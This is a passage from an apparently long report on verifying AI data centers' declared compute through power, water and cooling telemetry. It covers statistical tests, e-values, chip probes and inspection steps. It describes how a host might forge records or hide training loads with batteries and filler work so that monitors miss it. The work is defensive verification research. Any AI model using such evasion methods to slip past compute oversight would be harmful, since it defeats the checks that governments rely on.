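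*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for using several kinds of test, which is that an attack that escapes one type of detector may be visible to another. A forger therefore has to pass every test at once, including any the forger doesn't know about. This doesn't stop a forger who can report a complete and physically possible history. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and every actuator (the devices that act on the process, such as valves and pumps) can report readings that match the model's predictions exactly while the plant does something else. A host that supplies all its own records is in that position.

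### How realistic simulated records can be

Fabricating such a history for a data center requires a good simulator. Published simulators are meant for planning power supplies, and some parts of them are more realistic than others.

Vercellino and colleagues built their facility profiles from measured jobs, so the short-term fluctuations come from real chips. They cite a 99% correlation between software readings and metered power for Intel processors, but found no similar evidence for AMD processors, which the servers they describe use. They also ran their language-model job with the benchmark's default settings, and expect a tuned version would use multiple servers more efficiently. A record built from these profiles would therefore resemble a benchmark on four-GPU servers more than a frontier training run on 72-GPU racks.

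The simulated data that Kimpson and colleagues used to test their tracker is simpler still. It has the proportions of a single accelerator board, with a peak workload of 850 W and a constant overhead of 250 W. The model normally passes power from the chips to the meter unchanged, as if there were no power supplies or batteries in between. A real facility's meter shows the effects of that equipment, so a verifier might notice that they are missing.

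User demand is easier to imitate because companies and universities have published real examples. Vercellino and colleagues list a Microsoft data set of 44 million requests over nine days, another of more than 10 million requests over 213 days, and a log of 880,000 jobs from a Shanghai laboratory. A forger could model an invented inference record on any of them. A verifier can download the same files and search the host's record for matching stretches, just as it would search for repeated segments within the record.

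For cooling, output from the building simulator that Ko and colleagues extended would fail the timing check unless the host added the missing delay.

These published figures probably understate what a host could do. Researchers lack data from real facilities, but a host has its own archive and can tune a simulator until it reproduces last year's records. It can also alter genuine readings, which preserves details that no simulator includes, such as the 0.40 hertz cycle in Dominion's measurements.

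A blind trial would be the most useful measure of fidelity. Analysts would try to sort unlabeled genuine and simulated records from the same site. Load planners don't need such a trial, but a verifier does, because it would show how much weight to give a record that looks right. Until somebody runs one, it is safer to assume that a well-resourced host can simulate a single channel convincingly. Simulating all its channels together is harder, particularly if the host has to commit to the readings every few minutes.

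### When the readings are true

In a staged load, the host gives a false explanation for accurate readings. For example, the host might call 40 MW of hidden training "hardware testing", or disguise the training as inference, which would slow it down or require extra computation.

Staging is harder to control than forging. Urbina and colleagues found that an attacker who manipulates equipment runs a greater risk of detection than one who falsifies sensor readings, because the attacker can't fully predict how the real system will respond. A forger, by contrast, chooses exactly which numbers to report. True readings also limit how much hidden work is possible, but this limit is loose, as the calculation of β showed, so the verifier has to rely on the shape of the load curve as well.

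Energy storage weakens that evidence. The amount needed to flatten the load depends on how long each swing lasts. The table assumes a load of 100 MW that falls to 70 MW for about a third of each training cycle and to 20 MW when the job stops.

| Pattern | Storage needed to flatten it completely |
|---|---|
| Training cycle of 1.1 seconds | 2 kWh |
| A ten-minute stop | 13,000 kWh |
| Daily rhythm between 80 and 100 MW | 76,000 kWh |

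Backup batteries that can carry 100 MW for five minutes hold about 8,300 kWh. That is thousands of times the energy needed to hide the training cycle, but the batteries could hide it only if their electronics can charge and discharge once a second. They couldn't fully cover the ten-minute stop. Hiding a daily rhythm would take a large dedicated battery, which would probably be visible in satellite images.

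Storage therefore removes the fastest patterns first, including the cycle that the tracker follows, while slower patterns and the energy total remain. A host can also smooth its load without batteries by running filler work when the chips would otherwise slow down. In this example, that would raise average IT power from about 90 to 100 MW, which costs roughly $5 million a year at $60 per MWh. A utility may have required both a flat load curve and a large battery, so neither is suspicious by itself.

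### Metering closer to the chips

The verifier can recover the lost detail by measuring on the chips' side of the batteries. Meters on the distribution units would record the training cycle if the storage sits between those units and the grid. If the racks contain their own storage, or if the host smooths the load with filler work, the verifier has to look at individual chips.

Kimpson's current probe works at that level, but it responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, and he didn't measure voltage. The probe therefore can't replace an electricity meter, and a verifier would need both. He also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to defeat the detector, so his results don't show how the probe would perform against the forger considered here.

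Probes on every chip would be a serious intrusion. The verifier would need temporary access to the host's hardware to record what the declared work looks like, and the host would have to describe that work in detail. A probe that can distinguish reading a prompt from writing an answer also reveals something about how the host runs its service. At about 200,000 readings a second each, 27,800 probes would produce around 960 TB a day.

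Processing the readings in a sealed box at the site would reduce both problems. Kimpson's detector needs only 25 numbers per five-second window, or about 50 GB a day for the whole facility, and the raw signal could stay in the building. The host would still want to inspect the box, because it would distrust it as it would any foreign meter.

Sampling would reduce the cost further. If a tenth of the GPUs run hidden training, 44 probes on randomly chosen GPUs would have a 99% chance of covering at least one that does. This works only if the host can't move the hidden work to chips without probes. To prevent that, the verifier could put identical boxes on many more GPUs, most of them empty, or move the probes without notice. Both options would interrupt the host's operations more than a meter on the grid connection would.

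### Publishing the tests or keeping them secret

A verifier that keeps its tests secret makes it harder for a forger to practice against them. Rahman and Tajdari's work suggests that secrecy has some value, since their classifier did worst against disguises whose designer had inspected an earlier version of it. Secrecy also preserves the advantage of using several types of detector, because a forger can't prepare for one it doesn't know about.

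But secrecy offers limited protection. Simple signals defeated three of the four detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer tested, and creating those signals required no knowledge of the detectors. Hosts will also learn from experience which records prompt questions. The strongest tests rely on conservation of energy and water, which no verifier can keep secret.

Secret tests also leave a wrongly accused host unable to look for an error in the code, rerun the calculation or show that an ordinary sensor fault produces the same result. Other governments can't check the result either, and they might reasonably suspect that the verifier ran many tests and reported the one the host failed. Outside researchers couldn't look for mistakes such as the silent failures in Kimpson's monitor.

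The verifier can avoid much of this conflict by publishing its methods and keeping only certain choices secret until it has used them, much as cryptographers publish algorithms but keep keys secret. The secret choices could include which days the verifier will examine, which chips carry live probes, and where its own voltage recorder is. A host that knows the methods but not these choices still has to produce convincing telemetry for every day and every chip.

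A secret test signal follows the same principle. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues describe physical watermarking, in which the defender adds to the system a disturbance that an attacker can't reproduce. They couldn't use it because they had no control over pedestrians, but a verifier can switch an electrical load. Suppose it installs a sealed 1 MW load behind the example facility's IT meter and turns it on or off every minute in a secret random order. If the rest of the load varies by about 1 MW from minute to minute, a week of data is enough to measure the size of the switching to within about 0.02 MW. In a record scaled down by 10%, the switching would measure 0.9 MW instead of 1 MW.

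A host that subtracts a constant 10 MW would pass this test, but its record would be too low whenever the site idles. The 25,000 GPUs it declares under the small lie should draw about 18 MW when idle, but the record would show 10 MW.

For tests that depend on secrecy, the verifier can use the same commitment method that it asks of the host. Before it receives the data, it sends the host a hash of the test's code and threshold. If it later accuses the host, it reveals the code, so anybody can confirm that it didn't adjust the test after seeing the results, and the host can contest the finding in full. But each accusation exposes a test to every other host, so the verifier needs a supply of new tests and has to decide which cases justify revealing one.

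## From anomalies to a finding

Under an agreement covering many sites, the verifier would run these tests so often that even good tests would flag many honest hosts. Suppose 200 facilities submit records every month and the verifier applies five tests to each submission, all with a 1% false-alarm rate. That makes 12,000 tests a year, of which about 120 would be false alarms if every host were honest. If the tests are independent, an honest host has a 45% chance of at least one flag in a year.

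### How often a flag is right

The probability that a flagged host is cheating depends on the base rate, the share of all hosts that cheat. Suppose 2 of the 200 hosts cheat and a test catches 90% of cheaters. In one round, it flags 1.8 cheaters on average and about 2 of the 198 honest hosts, so about half of the flagged hosts are cheating.

| Cheaters among 200 hosts | Cheaters caught | Honest hosts flagged | Flags that are right |
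|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 2 | 37% | 1% | 27% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 72 | 90% | 1% | 98% |

The last row uses the 36% rate that Chinese inspectors found in badly polluted cities. Nobody knows the rate for AI data centers, so a verifier should work out its conclusions under several assumed rates.

A second flag helps only if it comes from different evidence. If a second test with the same error rates, on independent records, also flags the host, the 48% rises to about 99%. If it passes the host, the figure falls to about 8%. A flow meter that reads too high will cause the same heat check to fail every month, so the twelfth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

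### Combining tests

A pass or fail discards information, because a result just past the threshold counts the same as one far beyond it. The likelihood ratio keeps that information. It is the probability of the result if the host told a particular lie, divided by its probability if the host was honest. Multiplying the odds of a lie before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterward. If the errors are normally distributed:

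likelihood ratio = exp[(g × d − d²/2) / s²]

Here g is the observed gap between the evidence and the report, d is the average gap the lie would produce, and s is the standard error.

Suppose the example facility's operator tells the small lie, reporting 90 MW of IT power instead of 100. The verifier has three pieces of evidence, and each happens to indicate exactly 100 MW.

| Evidence | Gap | Standard error | Likelihood ratio |
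|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the coolant, measured with the verifier's instruments | 10 MW | 2.8 MW | 590 |
| Make-up water on the utility's meter, converted to IT power | 10 MW | 4.5 MW | 12 |
| Outside estimate of the site's total power | 12 MW | 6 MW | 7.4 |

If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 51,000, and a verifier who initially put the probability of fabrication at 1% would end up putting it above 99%. Without the heat measurement, the product is 87 and the probability rises only to 47%.

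Multiplying the ratios is wrong when tests share an error. For example, an analyst can estimate evaporation from the make-up water and again from the drained water, but both estimates use the same conductivity reading. If each estimate alone gives a ratio of 12, the pair gives 140 when their errors are independent, 27 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 12 when they are identical. Tests on a single set of host records usually share more than this, since one faulty sensor, clock or software update can affect them all.

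The three ratios in the table also share the reported figure of 90 MW. If a fault makes the host's IT meter read 10% low, all three gaps appear. The 51,000 is therefore strong evidence that the report is wrong, but it can't distinguish a lie from a broken meter.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false flag in a year near 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.2 million for each of the 12,000 tests. The threshold for the heat check would rise from 2.3 standard errors to 4.8, and the check's chance of catching the small lie would fall from 89% to 11%. It would still catch the large lie, which is at 14 standard errors.

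Such a strict threshold also requires knowing how often genuine readings contain errors that large. A normal distribution gives an estimate, but a clogged flow meter's errors don't follow that distribution. The correction for multiple tests is valid only if the verifier counts every test it ran, including those it didn't report.

### Letting evidence build up

The verifier can add up weak evidence over many months instead of setting a stricter threshold each month. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to this because their false alarms accumulate. A monthly test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 11% of honest hosts within a year, and a verifier who keeps testing until something fails will eventually accuse almost every host. Scientists make the same mistake when they check whether their results are significant before deciding to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022),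 in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

They recommend e-values for this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the host is honest. It works like the payout on a 1-unit bet against the host's honesty, which makes no money on average if the host is honest. A payout of 100 is evidence against the host because at most 1% of honest hosts can reach it. Otherwise, the average would exceed 1.

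A likelihood ratio is an e-value if the analyst chose the lie to test for and the model of honest behavior before seeing the data. Averaged over honest results, the ratio is the sum of P(result if honest) × P(result if lying) / P(result if honest). The honest probabilities cancel, leaving the probabilities under the lie, which add up to 1. An analyst who doesn't know the size of the lie can average the ratios for a 10 MW lie and a 40 MW lie, and the result will be at least half the larger ratio.

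Each month, the verifier multiplies the running total by the new e-value. By Ville's inequality, an honest host's total has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, point out that a second team can see a first team's promising results, run its own experiment and multiply the two e-values. Another government could likewise continue a case that the first verifier began.

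Kimpson and colleagues used this method for their day-long detection results. They converted the p-value of each five-minute window into an e-value:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, while a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.7, which reduces the total. The alarm threshold was 1,000. Each window was compared with 5,000 honest ones, so the largest possible e-value was about 35 and no single window could trigger an alarm. Three of 2,000 simulated days without the large training run produced false alarms, about what the guarantee allows.

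At the example facility, a water check with a 10% standard error catches the small lie only 11% of the time in a single month. Multiplying its monthly likelihood ratios together makes the check useful, because the product would typically reach 1,000 after about 11 months.

That calculation assumes the errors are independent from month to month. If the verifier's model of the cooling towers is always 11% too low, an honest host's total will grow just as fast. The verifier can allow for this by treating any constant error of up to 5% as honest. The small lie then takes about 37 months to reach 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues similarly warn that their own test's false alarms could be correlated over weeks at a real facility.

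A host could also exploit the running total by reporting honestly for two years, which drives the total far below 1, before starting to lie. To counter this, the verifier can start a new total every month for three years, count each one as 1 until it starts, and average all 36. The total that starts with the lie then has to reach 36,000 by itself, which takes about 17 months instead of 11.

### When the evidence overlaps

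When e-values share errors, the verifier can average them instead of multiplying them. Ramdas and colleagues note that an average of e-values is always an e-value, even if all of them come from the same data, provided the analyst fixed the weights beforehand. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that, when nothing is known about the dependence, essentially no other rule that treats the e-values alike does better. For the three ratios in the example, the average is about 200 and the product is 51,000, so the verifier could report much stronger evidence by showing that the tests are independent.

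E-values also help a verifier decide which of many facilities to flag. Ramdas and Wang describe the e-BH procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false, however the errors at different sites are related. With 200 facilities and a limit of 10%, the verifier can flag one site if its e-value is at least 2,000, two sites if both reach 1,000, or ten sites if all reach 200. The example facility could be flagged alone using the product but not using the average.

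Protection against repeated looking reduces sensitivity, and *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) points out that it is too conservative when the data are already complete, as in a single review of an old archive. The choice of e-value matters too. A simple one equals 100 when the host fails a 1% test and 0 when it passes, but when the monthly values are multiplied together, one pass would erase the evidence from all the other months.

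### Following up a flag

A sensible follow-up begins with the steps that reveal least about the host's business.

| Step | What it can explain or expose | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Check units, dates and clocks | Mismatched billing periods, wrong conversions, clock errors | Almost nothing new |
| Request raw readings and calibration logs | Drifting sensors, changed conversion factors, filled gaps | Fine detail about what kind of work ran and when it failed |
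| Request a second channel | Whether another instrument shows the same gap | Little for sewer bills; much more for the power of each rack |
| Run a known load under observation | Faulty meters, undeclared equipment | Computing time, and the efficiency of its chips and cooling |
| Inspect the site | Hidden cables, bypass pipes, undeclared racks | Its layout and hardware, and possibly its software |

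Many flags should end at the first step. Comparing a 33-day water bill with 30 days of telemetry shows a 10% excess, nearly the size of the small lie. Entering imperial gallons as U.S. gallons makes water use look 17% too low.

If the gap remains, the analyst redoes the conversion from the raw signals, inside the host's building if necessary, and checks the readings against their hashes. The verifier should pick a second channel that doesn't rely on the suspect instrument. If the coolant flow meter is in doubt, for instance, pump power is more useful than another calculation from the same flow readings.

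The known load helps distinguish a fault from fabrication. A meter that reads 10% low because of a fault will also read 10% low during the test. If the shortfall disappears while inspectors are present and returns when they leave, a fault is unlikely. A shortfall that persists could still come from a false conversion factor that the host left in place, so the inspectors also need to see where the software stores that factor. Running six one-hour load levels on all 27,800 GPUs would take about 167,000 GPU-hours away from the host's own work.

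Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which a verifier can demand when it suspects a violation.

Evidence that disappears is an exception to the order. The salt in cooling-tower water reflects only the last few days, and asking about water records would reveal the verifier's suspicions to the host. Inspectors should sample the water before asking any questions, if the agreement allows it.

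Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation. It starts with requests for clarification, which could go through a standing commission of experts from both sides, as in arms control. The verifier can then concentrate on the suspect site, for example by sampling more of its chips. This burdens the host too, which gives it a reason to keep careful records. Later steps release more information than the yes or no that a compliance test normally reports. A few kilobytes of output would help explain an anomaly and would be too little to hold a large model's weights, which could take terabytes, but it might leak an algorithm. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

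### What counts as proof

An accusation can make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The record is wrong | A gap larger than checked instruments allow, with at least one side measured independently of the host |
| The host falsified it | An unexplained change to a conversion factor, data that don't match their hashes, or a gap that closes only during visits |
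| The hidden power ran forbidden computing | Undeclared chips, job records, staff testimony, or readings from trusted probes |

Statistical tests mostly address the first claim. If the verifier's own instruments measure more heat in the coolant than the site's total reported power could produce, that establishes that the record is false, but not who changed it or what the extra power was for.

The required strength of evidence should also increase with the number of hosts. If a verifier accepts at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly accusing any of 200 honest hosts, it needs an e-value of 4,000 before declaring a record false. This threshold protects hosts only if the model of honest behavior is right, so the follow-up still has to rule out faults that the model omits.

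### How other fields treat statistical evidence

In Bolivia's 2019 presidential election, observers from the Organization of American States questioned a late shift in the count toward the incumbent, Evo Morales. The organization's auditors reported statistical evidence of manipulation along with physical evidence, including undeclared computer servers and irregular tally sheets. Morales resigned the day the preliminary audit came out, under pressure from protesters and the army. After his government had fallen, the political scientists Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez found that the shift could be explained without fraud, and that an apparent jump in the auditors' analysis came from their statistical method. The organization stood by its audit. The reanalysis doesn't establish that the election was clean, but it undercut the most prominent argument for fraud.

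Investigators of research fraud usually want the underlying data. Simonsohn's simulations started the two psychology cases, but university committees investigated before either researcher resigned. In the best-known failed case, the U.S. Office of Research Integrity accused the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari of fabricating data, relying partly on digit patterns in her notebooks, and an appeals panel cleared her in 1996. Investigators of old paper records can't rerun the original experiment on the same day with the same instruments, but a telemetry verifier can run a known load on the suspect equipment.

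Environmental regulators have used statistics mainly to decide where to look, as Chinese inspectors did with the five factories that a model ranked as suspicious. They have also acted on physical contradictions. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the rules allowed, although the cars passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but further tests found excess emissions. U.S. regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. The regulators could withhold approval without proving intent because the company had to account for its own product.

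### Whether a contradiction is enough

Some would use statistical findings only to trigger an inspection. They can point out that the published error rates for facility-wide tests come from simulations, and that honest operators' sites have faults nobody has thought to model. A false accusation between major powers could end an agreement, while an inspection would do much less damage. Other governments would also find an undeclared rack of chips easier to judge than a likelihood ratio.

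The opposing view is that an unexplained physical contradiction can justify a finding by itself. Digit patterns may have many innocent causes, but the 72 MW of electricity reported under the large lie can't produce a steady 100 MW of heat. Either an instrument is wrong or the report is, and the verifier can test the instruments. If only an inspection could establish a violation, a host could avoid a finding by refusing entry, unless the agreement treated refusal as a violation.

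The two views conflict most when trusted instruments show a large gap and the host blocks the follow-up. In that case, the argument for a finding seems stronger, provided that the agreement set the required gap size, the instruments and the reply deadline in advance. A small lie leaves a gap that the host can still attribute to overhead heat that reaches the water. Such a gap justifies demanding an inspection, but not accusing the host of hidden computing.

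An agreement could also treat a persistent, unexplained gap as a violation of the duty to report accurately. The verifier could then act without claiming to know how the missing power was used. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a host can't commit a serious violation through a series of doubtful ones. The penalty would have to grow for as long as the gap remained, or a host might accept it in exchange for 10 MW of hidden computing.
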